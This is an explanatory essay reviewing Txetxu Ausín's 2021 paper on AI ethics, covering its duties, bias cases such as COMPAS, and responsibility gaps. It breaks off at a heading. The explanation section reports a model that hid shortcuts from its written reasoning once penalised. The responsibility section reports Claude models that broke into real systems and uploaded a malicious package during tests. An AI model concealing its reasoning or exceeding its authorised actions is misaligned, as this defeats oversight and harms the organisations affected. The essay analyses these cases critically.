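# Txetxu Ausín's "Why Ethics for Artificial Intelligence? The Old, the New and the Spurious"

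## The essay, its case for ethics in AI, and the duties it calls old

*¿Por qué ética para la Inteligencia Artificial?* (2021), or "Why Ethics for Artificial Intelligence?", is a sixteen-page essay in Spanish by the philosopher Txetxu Ausín. It belongs to AI ethics, the branch of applied ethics concerned with how people should design, use and govern artificial intelligence. The essay follows the order of its subtitle, "The old, the new and the spurious". Under "the old", Ausín lists six duties that apply to AI and other technologies alike. "The new" covers three demands more specific to AI: explaining a system's decisions, avoiding bias, and settling who is responsible for the outcome. "The spurious" covers misuses of ethics, above all by companies that offer voluntary codes in place of law.

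Ausín has held a tenured post at the Institute of Philosophy of the Spanish National Research Council (CSIC) since 2007, according to his curriculum vitae (Ausín Díez, 2023). His fields are public ethics, bioethics, human rights and the philosophy of disruptive technologies. He founded *Dilemata*, an online journal of applied ethics, and sat on the Basque Government's public ethics commission from 2017 to 2021. He also chaired the CSIC's ethics committee from 2022 to 2025, according to the biography beside his *A Fuzzy-Logic Approach to Bioethics* (2013) on the website of Globernance, an institute for the study of democratic governance.

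The essay appeared in *Sociología y Tecnociencia*, a University of Valladolid journal, which received it in June 2021 and accepted it that August. It came out of three publicly funded projects. The European Union funded INBOTS, on inclusive robotics, and EXTEND, on connecting the nervous system to machines. A foundation of the Murcia region funded BIODAT, on the ethics and law of health data. Ausín Díez lists budgets of just under three million euros for each European project and 39,000 euros for BIODAT. Because of these projects, the essay covers brain interfaces and medical records more than most general essays on AI do.

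All this was more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Ausín mostly has in mind software that recognises faces, profiles consumers, or predicts crime and illness. He gives only half a sentence, under the first duty, to existential risk, the possibility that a technology could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

### The case for ethics

Ausín starts from the claim that artefacts are not neutral, which he takes from the political theorist Langdon Winner's 1980 article *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* Winner argued that a design can shift power before anyone misuses it, contrary to the common defence that a technology's harm comes from people who misuse it. One of his cases was the mechanical tomato harvester, which was too expensive for small growers. It favoured large growers and drove many small ones out, and nobody had to intend that result. Ausín concludes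 that people should judge a technology by the forms of power and authority it creates as well as by its efficiency. This is a modest first step, because a design can have political effects that aren't bad, and Winner's argument leaves open who should judge.

Ausín next turns to scale, calling AI "disruptive" because it transforms whole social, economic and natural systems. Sensors in household objects, vehicles, phones, medical devices and public squares feed data to algorithms, and people increasingly make decisions together with machines. The result is a sociotechnical system in which people, devices, data and rules work together and have to be judged together. Their interaction has effects that nobody planned or controls. Ausín asserts this more than he argues for it, and his only reference for it is a link to a research programme on socially disruptive technologies. He also recognizes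 AI's benefits, and opens the essay with examples such as forecasting epidemics, finding side effects of medicines and sparing people dangerous work.

Ausín uses the idea of "post-normal science" to consider who should make decisions about AI, given how much it changes and how unpredictably. The philosophers of science Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz set out the idea in *Science for the Post-Normal Age* (1993) with environmental risk in mind. It concerns policy questions where the facts are uncertain, people dispute the values, the stakes are high and the decision is urgent. In a short guide to the idea, Funtowicz (2021) gives the example of rising seas. Nobody knows exactly how far or how fast the water will come, much of the built environment is at stake, people disagree about what to save, and time to decide is running out.

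Funtowicz sorts problems by how uncertain the system is and how much is at stake in the decision. When both are low, ordinary expertise is enough. As either rises, the problem needs professional skill and judgement. When either is high, specialists cannot settle the matter alone, and the people affected by the decision should help check the quality of the evidence. Funtowicz and Ravetz call this wider group an "extended peer community". It is useful because local people often know which data fit local conditions, and they have anecdotes and informal surveys that no laboratory has collected. Funtowicz grants that self-interest biases them, but replies that specialists are biased too. He also insists that post-normal science complements ordinary science rather than replacing it.

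Post-normal science fits AI less closely than Ausín suggests. Funtowicz's axes are for classifying problems, but Ausín applies the label "post-normal" to entire fields, including AI, robotics, synthetic biology and brain–computer interfaces. Many questions about AI are ordinary ones. For example, a well-run trial can show whether a program reads X-rays as accurately as a radiologist. Whether a health service should let the program decide who gets a scan first is much closer to the post-normal case, because people will disagree about what counts as a fair queue even when they agree on the error rates. The argument therefore supports public deliberation about some decisions on AI, but doesn't establish which ones.

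Post-normal science was also less settled than readers of the essay would guess. Ravetz (2006), in *Post-Normal Science and the complexity of transitions towards sustainability*, wrote that it was "approaching obsolescence" and needed renewal, and described the extended peer community as an "essentially political idea". Fifteen years later, Funtowicz still presented post-normal science as a form of enquiry and more than politics or participation. Either view is compatible with Ausín's position, because he needs only the conclusion that experts should not decide alone. A political argument for that conclusion would serve him as well as one about the quality of evidence.

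Ausín turns to responsible research and innovation (RRI) as a way of putting deliberation into practice. RRI is the European Union's policy of opening research to public participation and ethical review from the start. Ausín gives it four principles of governance: anticipation, reflexivity, deliberation and responsibility. He does not define them individually, but their general sense is that researchers should think ahead about what their work may do, question their own assumptions, discuss the work with the people it will affect, and answer for it. RRI's six policy agendas are citizen participation, gender equality in research teams, science education, ethics, open access to results, and governance arrangements that share responsibility between institutions and interested groups. The European Commission promoted the policy through Horizon 2020, the research programme that also funded INBOTS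 and EXTEND.

Two things limit what RRI can do for the argument. First, its "ethics" agenda is narrow. As Ausín describes it, the agenda promotes scientific integrity and aims to prevent unacceptable research practices. The wider questions he wants asked, about what a technology is for and whom it empowers, would have to come in through public participation. Second, a funding policy mostly influences people who apply for the funds, and companies build much of the AI in use with their own money. A condition attached to a three-million-euro grant does not apply to the largest technology companies' capital spending, which passed 400 billion dollars in 2025, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026), a report by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body.

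Ausín also argues that AI needs ethics to build trust, which is the weakest of his reasons. The English abstract of *Why Ethics for Artificial Intelligence?* presents ethical analysis "not as an end in itself, but to generate citizen trust" in technologies and in the institutions behind them. In his conclusion, Ausín explains that a new technology is a mere novelty until a community adopts it, that adoption depends on the community's values, and that ignorance of AI now causes fear and rejection. That may be true, but distrust is sometimes correct. If an ethical review found that a city should not install face recognition in its streets, the review would have done its job while lowering public acceptance of the system. Elsewhere in the essay, Ausín calls ethics basically a matter of asking questions, including whether a technology makes sense at all, and that view is hard to reconcile with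 treating ethics as a means to acceptance. The argument from power and uncertainty does not need the appeal to trust and is stronger without it.

### Six inherited duties

Ausín calls his first group of duties old because philosophers had worked on them well before the present wave of AI. He names Evandro Agazzi, Jürgen Habermas, Gilbert Hottois and Carl Mitcham among them. The duties already applied to other technologies, but they are more pressing for AI because it can change more. He describes them as minimum requirements that protect individuals, society and the environment.

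The duty to minimise harm covers imposing risk as well as deliberate injury, so a developer who exposes people to danger has to justify doing so even if nothing goes wrong. Ausín wants safety standards with a clear procedure for measuring, testing and certifying how a system works. He counts harm to groups as well as to individuals, and asks for special attention to vulnerable people and to "existential or systemic" risks. The second duty, to maximise benefit, requires that the likely gains outweigh the possible risks to people, communities and the environment. Anyone who processes large amounts of data has to have a well-defined purpose and show that the processing is necessary, works and serves the common good. Disadvantaged populations should share in the gains, especially where the research takes place in developing countries.

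Respect for autonomy means that people keep the power to choose which decisions they make for themselves. They should also take part in the reuse of their data as collaborators, not just as sources. Ausín includes workers' rights under autonomy too. AI depends on "ghost workers", who label images and text in tiny paid tasks, often in very poor conditions, and he calls for protecting their rights along the whole subcontracting chain.

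The fourth duty covers both privacy and personal identity. Ausín wants safeguards against leaks, opaque data collection and re-identification, in which someone works out who is in a supposedly anonymous data set. On identity, he worries that systems that monitor the brain and adapt to it might alter how users experience themselves. He therefore endorses the proposed "neurorights", which would protect mental privacy, mental integrity and psychological continuity.

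Protecting the environment and future generations means saving energy and running data centres on clean power. Ausín rejects the idea that a digital economy is weightless, citing the figure about desktop computers that is checked in the last part of this section. The sixth duty is to promote inclusion and justice, which Ausín divides into recognition and allocation. Recognition means taking account of everyone with an interest in a project, at every stage. Allocation means distributing scarce resources with equality and access in mind, so that AI does not widen the digital divide. He favours open algorithms and shared knowledge, and quotes Miguel Luengo-Oroz's proposal that solidarity should be a core principle of AI, with prosperity and burdens shared.

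Much of this is familiar from medical ethics. Avoiding harm, doing good, respecting autonomy and acting justly are the four principles of Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's standard textbook of biomedical ethics, first published in 1979. Ausín does not cite the book, but the overlap is good evidence that these duties are inherited. The problems he lists under them are often recent, such as micro-tasks for training algorithms and devices that adapt to a user's brain, so "old" makes sense only as a description of the duties.

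### Care, and what happens when duties collide

Ausín grounds the six duties in the ethics of care, drawing on the political theorist Joan Tronto. (The paper dates her *Caring Democracy* to 1993, but that book came out in 2013; her 1993 book was *Moral Boundaries*.) Care ethics starts from the fact that everyone is helpless at some times of life and relies on others at most times, whereas many moral theories start from independent adults who make choices or agreements. From this vulnerability and dependence it derives duties to prevent or reduce harm, and it treats attending to need as a central moral task and also a political one. It suits Ausín's subject better than a theory of free contracts between equals, because people rarely choose the systems that score or profile them and can seldom inspect them.

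In a footnote, Ausín adds that other approaches could justify the same duties, and mentions consequentialism (judging acts by their results), virtue ethics (judging them by the character they express) and deontology (judging them by duties and rights). People who disagree about the foundations can therefore still accept the list, but this also means that the list depends little on care. The choice of theory would make a difference when duties conflict, and Ausín does not discuss conflicts.

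A hospital might want to pool its patients' records with those of other hospitals to train a program that spots rare side effects of medicines. The duty to maximise benefit favours pooling, but the duty to protect privacy counts against it, because a rare diagnosis together with an age and a postcode may be enough to identify someone. Deleting those details protects patients but can spoil the data for the people with unusual conditions who stood to gain most. A consequentialist would weigh expected lives saved against expected harm from exposure. A deontologist might refuse without the patients' consent, even if the expected benefit outweighed the harm. A care ethicist would probably ask which patients are most exposed, what they say they need, and who will look after them if their names get out.

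Ausín does not rank the duties, and his wording adds to the difficulty. He calls all six "minimum" requirements, but two of them tell developers to minimise or maximise something. A minimum must always be met, whereas a quantity to maximise can be traded off against other goals, and the hospital needs to know which kind of rule privacy is. The proportionality test under the second duty comes closest to an answer. The hospital would have to show that it needs the identifying details, that the program works, and that the purpose is limited. That would rule out careless pooling, but it would not settle the case in which the details are both useful and dangerous. For that case Ausín offers only the deliberation he has already argued for, with patients taking part. This is a reasonable position, and it makes the six duties a list of what the participants must consider. Ausín knew the subject well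 from BIODAT, which was about health data, and from work he published with Belén Andreu in 2020 on health data and contact-tracing apps during the pandemic.

### The weight of a desktop computer

Ausín supports most of the old duties with argument, but for the environmental one he also gives a figure that anyone can check. He writes, without citing a source, that making a desktop computer takes more than 100 times its weight in fossil fuel, while for a car or a refrigerator the ratio is practically one to one.

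The figure goes back to *Computers and the Environment*, a 2003 book that Ruediger Kuehr and Eric Williams edited for the United Nations University, where the ratio of fossil fuel to computer weight is about ten. The university's *Study tallies environmental cost of computer boom* (2004) says that an average desktop and monitor weigh 24 kilograms and take at least 240 kilograms of fossil fuel to make, along with 22 kilograms of chemicals and 1,500 kilograms of water. Making a car or refrigerator takes one to two times its weight in fossil fuel. *Life cycle emissions of a computer*, from the Norwegian environmental information centre GRID-Arendal, quotes Williams as putting the fuel at "some ten times the weight of the computer itself".

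The extra zero probably came from an earlier Spanish text. In *Lo pequeño no es tan hermoso*, an article on the environmental costs of consumer electronics, Bellver Soroa (2013) cited Kuehr and Williams and correctly gave the weight of the fuel as 240 kilograms, but then wrote that this was more than "cien veces" (a hundred times) the weight of the computer. Both figures can be right only if the computer weighs less than two and a half kilograms. Ausín's sentence follows Bellver Soroa's almost word for word, including the comparison with a car or a refrigerator, so he most likely took it from there, directly or through another text. Bellver Soroa had already corrected the ratio to ten in a footnote to *Costes y restricciones ecológicas al capitalismo digital* (2019).

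Even after correcting this large, tenfold error, making a computer took several times more fuel per kilogram than making a refrigerator, which is enough to show that digital goods take physical resources to make. The bigger weakness is that the example is barely relevant to the environmental impact of AI, because it is a desktop with a bulky glass monitor from around 2003 and most AI now runs in data centres.

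Ausín makes a stronger claim about data centres, writing that their emissions are so colossal that they call the whole development of AI into question. He cites Alan Winfield but gives no figure. Recent data partly support the claim. The IEA estimates that the world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, about 1.5% of world demand, though this includes ordinary computing as well as AI. In *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, the agency reports that their use rose by 17% that year, compared with 3% for electricity use overall, and that use in centres specialising in AI rose by half. It expects data centres to use about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, or some 3% of world demand.

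The energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, according to the IEA, but newer uses such as video generation and software agents can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than a simple text answer. The agency projects data-centre emissions of around 350 million tonnes in 2035, about 2% of the global power sector's emissions that year. This is a good reason for Ausín's demand that data centres run on clean power, but the global figures are far too small to cast doubt on AI as a whole. The strain is much greater in some places. The IEA expects data centres to cause nearly half of the rise in American electricity use by 2030.

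## What the essay calls new: explanation, bias and responsibility

Ausín cautiously writes that his three newer demands "in some way" set ethical reflection on AI apart, a much weaker claim than that nobody had made them before. Philosophers had already argued about whether computers raise new moral problems. In *What Is Computer Ethics?* (1985), James Moor held that computers are special because people can program them for almost any task with inputs, outputs and logical steps. He argued that they therefore keep creating situations that no existing rule covers, which he called "policy vacuums". Deborah Johnson, in her textbook *Computer Ethics* (1985), thought that computers mostly pose new versions of standard moral problems.

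Both can be right, because a problem may be old in general and new in its details. It is more useful to ask whether the older answers still work once a system learns from data. Ortiz de Zarate (2023) sees newer algorithms' ability to learn from experience as the main change from earlier technology, since conventional algorithms depended entirely on their programmers.

### Explaining and auditing decisions

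AI now informs decisions about health care, civil rights, criminal justice and credit, so Ausín wants outsiders to be able to audit it. He also wants decisions that affect health, policing, punishment or social aid to be traceable, with a record of how each was made, who took part and what resulted. And he wants developers to give citizens explanations they can understand, without waiting to be asked. Meeting one of these requirements doesn't guarantee meeting the others, since a system may satisfy an auditor but still be incomprehensible to a person whose loan it refused.

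Companies often resist audits by pointing to trade secrets, and Ausín proposes giving independent authorities the power to inspect. The American program COMPAS, sold by Northpointe (now equivant) to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime, illustrates the problem. It calculates scores from 137 questions, which defendants answer or officials fill in from criminal records. The non-profit newsroom ProPublica investigated COMPAS in 2016 and reported in *Machine Bias* that Northpointe had described the basics of the formula, which include education and employment, but kept the exact calculations secret as proprietary. A defendant with a high score therefore could not find out what had raised it.

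Cynthia Rudin, Caroline Wang and Beau Coker later used public data to infer parts of the COMPAS formula. In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, they dispute some of ProPublica's claims about what the formula contains and conclude that COMPAS scores may often be miscomputed. Ausín's proposal would work well here, because an inspector sworn to secrecy could check a score without publishing the formula.

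It would work less well for deep learning, in which training adjusts a huge number of numerical settings that no programmer chose. Northpointe knew its own formula, but the developer of a deep-learning system can hand over every number in it and still be unable to tell the inspector why the system rejected an applicant. Ausín gives only one sentence to this problem, conceding that the process of such systems is hard to explain. The demand for explanation is old, but this obstacle to meeting it is newer. Moor had already worried in 1985 about "invisible" calculations too complex for anyone to check, though programmers had at least written the steps of those calculations.

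Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Reading it may help overcome the obstacle, but the reasoning can leave out shortcuts the model took. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The model could avoid the penalty either by not taking a shortcut or by not writing about it. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

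*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes accidents similar to Google's at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. (CoT stands for "chain of thought", the written reasoning.) The post warns that later models could partly inherit the habit if developers use such reasoning to start training them.

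The reasoning in Google's case was readable, so it would have met a demand for an explanation people can understand, but it was a worse guide to what the model had done. An auditor therefore has to compare explanations with behaviour. For this reason, Ausín was right to put explaining and auditing under one heading, although he does not make this argument himself.

### Bias in the data and in the software

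Ausín describes bias as a prejudice in how people process information, a tendency to perceive reality in a distorted way. He thinks it can enter AI when developers train a system on data that already contain the prejudice, or when the software adopts a tendency in society because doing so makes its predictions more accurate.

His best-known example concerns photographs of people cooking. In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) worked with about 60,000 photographs of 212 activities and trained a program to label who was doing what. In the training photographs, 33% of the cooks were men and 67% were women, a gap of 34 percentage points. On photographs it had not seen, the program labelled 16% of the cooks as men and 84% as women, doubling the gap to 68 points.

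If a picture leaves the cook's sex unclear, a program trained for accuracy does best to guess "woman" every time, because two cooks in three are women. Those guesses raise the share of cooks it labels as women above two in three, which requires no hostility to women.

But cooking was an unusually strong case. The average amplification across activities was 5 points, and Zhao and colleagues found amplification in only 46% of them. Ausín writes as if models trained on biased data always increase the bias, which goes further than the study. He also leaves out the remedy it tested. Zhao and colleagues forced the program's predictions as a whole to stay close to the proportions in the training data, which cut the average amplification by about 40% with almost no loss of accuracy. For cooking, the men's share rose only from 16% to 20%. Even a complete success would only have brought it back to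 33%, because the method removes the imbalance the software added but not the original one.

Ausín also reports a Carnegie Mellon University study as showing that women are less likely to receive job advertisements on Google. Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2014), in *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, found a narrower difference, in advertisements for a coaching service for "$200k+" executive jobs. They set the gender to male on half of 1,000 simulated browsers and to female on the other half, then sent them all to the same 100 employment websites. On the *Times of India* site, Google then showed these advertisements 1,852 times to the male group and 318 times to the female group.

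Some other job advertisements went mostly to female profiles. One for jobs at Goodwill, a charity, appeared 121 times to female profiles and 39 times to male ones. The difference was in the kind of job, which is arguably as worrying as a difference in number. The difference also depended heavily on one advertiser. When Datta and colleagues repeated the experiment two months later, the coaching advertisements had almost disappeared. All 48 that remained went to male profiles, but the overall difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant.

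Ausín uses predictive policing as an example of social bias passed on through software. Police send more officers to districts where a program forecasts crime, and the officers make more arrests there, which reinforces the district's bad position. The mechanism is plausible, but he gives no measurements for it. He also includes automation bias, the tendency of pilots, doctors and other operators to trust a machine's recommendation over their own judgement.

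Bias is the least novel of the three demands. In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum had already distinguished bias that exists in society beforehand, bias that technical choices introduce, and bias that emerges once people use a system. All of Ausín's examples fit these categories. The imbalance in the cooking photographs existed beforehand, the program's amplification of it was technical, and the policing loop emerges in use. One of Friedman and Nissenbaum's cases, which Moor had also discussed in 1985, was a flight-booking system that favoured the airlines that owned it, without any machine learning.

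### What more data can fix

In the same passage, Ausín writes that biases never disappear as the sample grows, and that this is why they are "biases and not confounders". He is right that a larger sample does not remove bias, but it does not remove confounding either, so his reason for distinguishing the two is wrong.

A confounder is a third factor that influences both a supposed cause and its supposed effect. People who carry cigarette lighters get lung cancer more often than people who don't, because smokers carry lighters. Surveying ten million people instead of a thousand would measure this association more precisely but wouldn't remove it.

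A larger sample reduces only random error, which is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points, and a poll of 4,000 about one and a half. If the pollster reaches only people who answer landlines, the larger poll will be about as wrong as the smaller one but will look more trustworthy.

Confounding and biased samples need different remedies. A researcher can deal with confounding by measuring the third factor and adjusting for it, or by assigning people at random. Datta and colleagues assigned their browsers at random, so they could conclude that the gender setting itself changed the advertisements. A developer with a biased sample needs different data or a different way of using them. Even with this correction, Ausín is right on the practical point that technology companies cannot get rid of prejudice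 just by collecting more data.

### COMPAS and the meaning of "biased"

ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS is the most serious case in the essay, and Ausín gets some of it wrong. He attributes the program to the US Department of Justice and says the department uses it to predict reoffending by prisoners. COMPAS's users were state and county authorities. ProPublica's data came from the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, where officials used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

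The federal courts had developed a different tool for people on supervision after release. ProPublica noted in 2016 that a bill to require risk assessments in federal prisons was still pending. Congress enacted such a requirement in the First Step Act of 2018, and the Justice Department built its own program, PATTERN. By 2021 the department was scoring prisoners, but not with the software in the investigation that Ausín cites.

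ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters matched COMPAS scores from 2013 and 2014 to later criminal records. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, and any score above "low" as higher risk. The table gives the results for black and white defendants, with reoffending rates calculated from ProPublica's counts.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
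| --- | --- | --- |
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low risk, among those who did reoffend | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

Ausín writes that the program labels black defendants twice as badly as white ones, which accurately describes only the second row. After adjusting for age, sex, earlier crimes and later reoffending, ProPublica found that black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score. Ausín adds that the penal system treated black defendants more harshly as a result. That may well have happened, but ProPublica's analysis compared scores with later arrests and did not measure what judges did.

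Northpointe replied in equivant's *Response to ProPublica* that its scales were equally accurate for both groups. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, also rejected the charge of racial bias. They had a point, since the bottom row of the table shows that a higher-risk score meant nearly the same thing whatever the defendant's race.

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova explained in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017) how both sides could be right about the numbers. Four quantities in any such test have to satisfy this equation:

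FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the share of a group that reoffends. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool rates higher risk. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people rated higher risk who reoffend. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool rates low risk.

Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.3 in two groups of 1,000 people each, and that 50% of one group and 30% of the other reoffend. In the group with 500 reoffenders, the tool catches 350. Since 60% of its warnings are correct, it issued about 583, of which 233 were false. That is 47% of the 500 people who did not reoffend. In the group with 300 reoffenders, it catches 210 and issues 350 warnings. The 140 false ones fall on 700 non-reoffenders, a rate of 20%. The tool is equally accurate for both groups by Northpointe's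 measure, yet a non-reoffender in the group with more reoffenders is more than twice as likely to get a warning.

A similar effect accounts for much of the gap in Broward County. Putting the white reoffending rate into the equation, with the other figures for black defendants unchanged, lowers their false positive rate from 45% to about 27%. Barenstein (2019) showed in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* that a faulty cutoff date in the data had inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The rates in the table's top and bottom rows are therefore too high, but correcting the error barely changes the false positive and false negative rates.

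Nobody can equalise all of these measures unless groups reoffend at the same rate or the tool makes no mistakes. A county that wanted equal false positive rates could require a higher score before it detained a black defendant, but then the same score would have different consequences depending on the defendant's race. Ausín's instruction to avoid bias does not help the county choose. The county has to make a moral and political judgement about how bad it is to jail someone who would have done no harm, compared with releasing someone who will commit a crime.

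The reoffending rates are also questionable because they count arrests, which makes Ausín's policing loop more relevant to COMPAS than he notices. If police patrol black neighbourhoods more heavily, part of the difference between the groups reflects policing, and a score that predicts arrests equally well for everyone can still be unfair.

These difficulties are older than AI. ProPublica took its method of counting errors from a 2006 study by Kevin Whiteacre of the Salvation Army, who examined a risk questionnaire at a work-release programme for 532 men. The questionnaire wrongly classified 42.7% of African Americans as high risk, compared with 27.7% of white men.

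### Many hands and many connected things

Ausín describes the problem of responsibility as one of "many hands and many connected things". The phrase "many hands" goes back to the political theorist Dennis Thompson, who wrote in 1980 that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for a government's decisions because so many officials contribute to them. Ausín adds connected devices to this problem. He sees designers, manufacturers, maintenance staff and users as a network of distributed responsibility, in which none of them controls the whole outcome.

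In the Carnegie Mellon experiment, for example, Datta and colleagues showed that the gender setting changed the advertisements, but they could not say who was to blame. The coaching company might have asked Google to show its advertisements to men, Google's software might have learned that men clicked on them more often, or other advertisers might have paid more to reach women.

Ausín leaves open the main questions of what counts as autonomy in a machine, what duties follow for the machine and the people behind it, and whether existing law is adequate. He suggests that artefacts might bear degrees of responsibility in proportion to their intelligence, much as people have degrees of competence. This is the least convincing idea in his account, because a program cannot pay compensation, and any blame assigned to it is blame that its makers and operators no longer have to answer for.

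Andreas Matthias, whom Ausín does not cite, makes the best argument that AI creates a new problem of responsibility. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Matthias argued that the maker of a machine that keeps learning cannot predict what it will do, and that people are not to blame for what they could neither predict nor control. There may therefore be nobody to blame for what such a machine does, whereas Thompson's responsible officials existed but were hard to identify.

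Recent events raise some doubt about that argument. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions when Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests, all built by one outside partner. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. They were running without their usual cyber safeguards, as is standard in such tests. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

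Security experts interviewed by Simmons (2026), in *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say*, mainly concluded that organisations need stronger operational controls. That places most of the responsibility on the people who set up and supervised the tests. But in a separate test, staff at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and it still took unauthorised actions. A wrong setting therefore cannot be the whole explanation. The false instructions would partly excuse a person in the models' position, but less so as evidence grew that the targets were real.

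Anthropic bears the most responsibility, because it trained the models, ran them without safeguards and relied on isolation that did not exist. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) accepts much of this. It blames a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It adds that the company had described both faults in earlier reports.

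That admission matters for Matthias's argument because Anthropic knew the tendency, even though it could not have predicted which systems its models would enter. The owner of a dog that bites is similarly responsible without knowing whom it will bite next. The partner should answer for the faulty connection, but that does not reduce what Anthropic owes the organisations whose systems the models entered.

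Those organisations also depended on Anthropic to find the intrusions and report them. Its first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed the records containing the fourth incident, which dated from January 2026. Staff came across them in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. Without the traceable records that Ausín asks for under his first demand, nobody would have known about the intrusions or been able to hold anyone responsible for them.

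## What the essay calls spurious: codes of principles and ethics used to avoid law

Ausín uses "the spurious" to mean misuses of ethics. He complains that organisations have published too many overlapping codes, that a few highly developed countries dominate the debate, and that people treat ethics as a recipe book. He thinks the worst misuse is by large technology companies, which use ethics as an alibi to avoid regulation. He comes closest to discussing hype in his conclusion, where he criticises both fear caused by ignorance and "solutionism", the belief that AI and related technologies will fix all our economic, social and environmental problems.

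These complaints fill little more than a page, and nearly all the evidence for them is in four works Ausín cites. Those works support some of the complaints much better than others.

### Too many codes, from too few countries

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, found 84 documents that set out ethical principles or guidelines for AI, 88% of which appeared after 2016. They searched web pages that collect such documents, went through Google results for phrases such as "AI principles", and followed references until April 2019. They grouped the values in the documents under eleven principles. The table lists these principles beside the duties in Ausín's essay.

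| Principle | Documents, out of 84 | Nearest duty in the essay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transparency | 73 | Explain and audit |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | Promote inclusion and justice; avoid bias |
| Avoiding harm | 60 | Minimise harm |
| Responsibility | 60 | Settle who is responsible |
| Privacy | 47 | Protect privacy and identity |
| Doing good | 41 | Maximise benefit |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | Respect autonomy |
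| Trust | 28 | None, though the essay aims to build it |
| Sustainability | 14 | Protect the environment |
| Dignity | 13 | None |
| Solidarity | 6 | Part of inclusion and justice |

No principle appears in every document, but five appear in more than half. The agreement is partly superficial, because the documents differ on what a principle means, why it matters, whom it concerns and how to carry it out. Under transparency, for example, some recommend that developers publish source code, and others that they disclose a system's limitations. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations were the main supporters of audits, while companies mostly suggested technical solutions.

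Ausín credits the legal scholar Margarita Robles Carrillo with the point, made in *Artificial Intelligence: From Ethics to Law* (2020), that so many codes cause confusion, duplicated work and noise. He takes a count of more than 70 recommendations from Floridi's *Translating Principles into Practices of Digital Ethics* (2019) but uses nothing else from the article, although the rest would have helped him more than the count. Floridi thinks the codes differ more in wording than in content, and he warns of "ethics shopping", in which an organisation picks whichever principles justify what it already does. That is a better objection than noise because it explains who gains from having so many codes.

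The survey also supports the complaint about rich countries. The United States and the United Kingdom produced 34 of the 84 documents, and no African or South American country produced one of its own. But Jobin and colleagues included only documents in English, German, French, Italian and Greek. A Brazilian or Argentine code would have needed a translation to be included, and China is missing too, so the gaps partly reflect the languages of the search. Jobin and colleagues acknowledge that their results may lean towards English.

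Robles Carrillo reached a similar conclusion in *La gobernanza de la inteligencia artificial*. She found that most international initiatives were in bodies that include technologically developed countries, and she called for universal mechanisms. Excluding other countries also does practical harm. Floridi describes "ethics dumping", in which an organisation does research abroad that would be unacceptable at home and then imports the results. For example, a European company could train face recognition on people in a country with weak privacy law and bring the finished software back. Those people would have had little say in the codes meant to protect them.

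### Ethics as a recipe book

Ausín thinks that a set of principles and good intentions about using a technology leaves out the main job of ethics, which is to ask whether the technology makes sense at all. Ausín and Robles Carrillo (2021) had made this point more clearly a few months earlier in *Ética y Derecho en la Revolución Digital*, where they argue that principles are a result of ethics and should not be confused with ethics itself. A glut of principles therefore does not show that anyone has had an ethical debate.

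In their survey, Jobin and colleagues found it unclear which principles should take priority, how to resolve conflicts between them and who should enforce them. One common proposal was to collect larger and more diverse data sets to reduce bias. Another was to give people more control over their data, which may well make such data sets harder to collect.

Principles for using a technology responsibly can leave out the question of whether to use it at all, as a dispute in California shows. In 2018 the state passed a bill to replace cash bail and expand the use of risk scores in deciding whom to jail before trial. ProPublica had investigated scores of this kind in Florida. The Partnership on AI, founded in 2016 by Microsoft, Google and its subsidiary DeepMind, Facebook, IBM and Amazon, drafted a statement setting minimum requirements for using such scores responsibly. Rodrigo Ochigame, then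 a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, and three colleagues objected that courts should not adopt the scores at all. A coalition of campaign groups agreed, arguing that no scoring tool could correct for racial disparities in policing.

The draft assumed that courts would use the scores and discussed how they should do so, which is what Ausín complains about. But in its final report, in April 2019, the Partnership listed ten requirements, called them largely unfulfilled, and urged authorities to address them before using the tools any further. A list of requirements can therefore lead authorities to reject a tool, if somebody checks whether the tool meets them.

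### Ethics as an alibi

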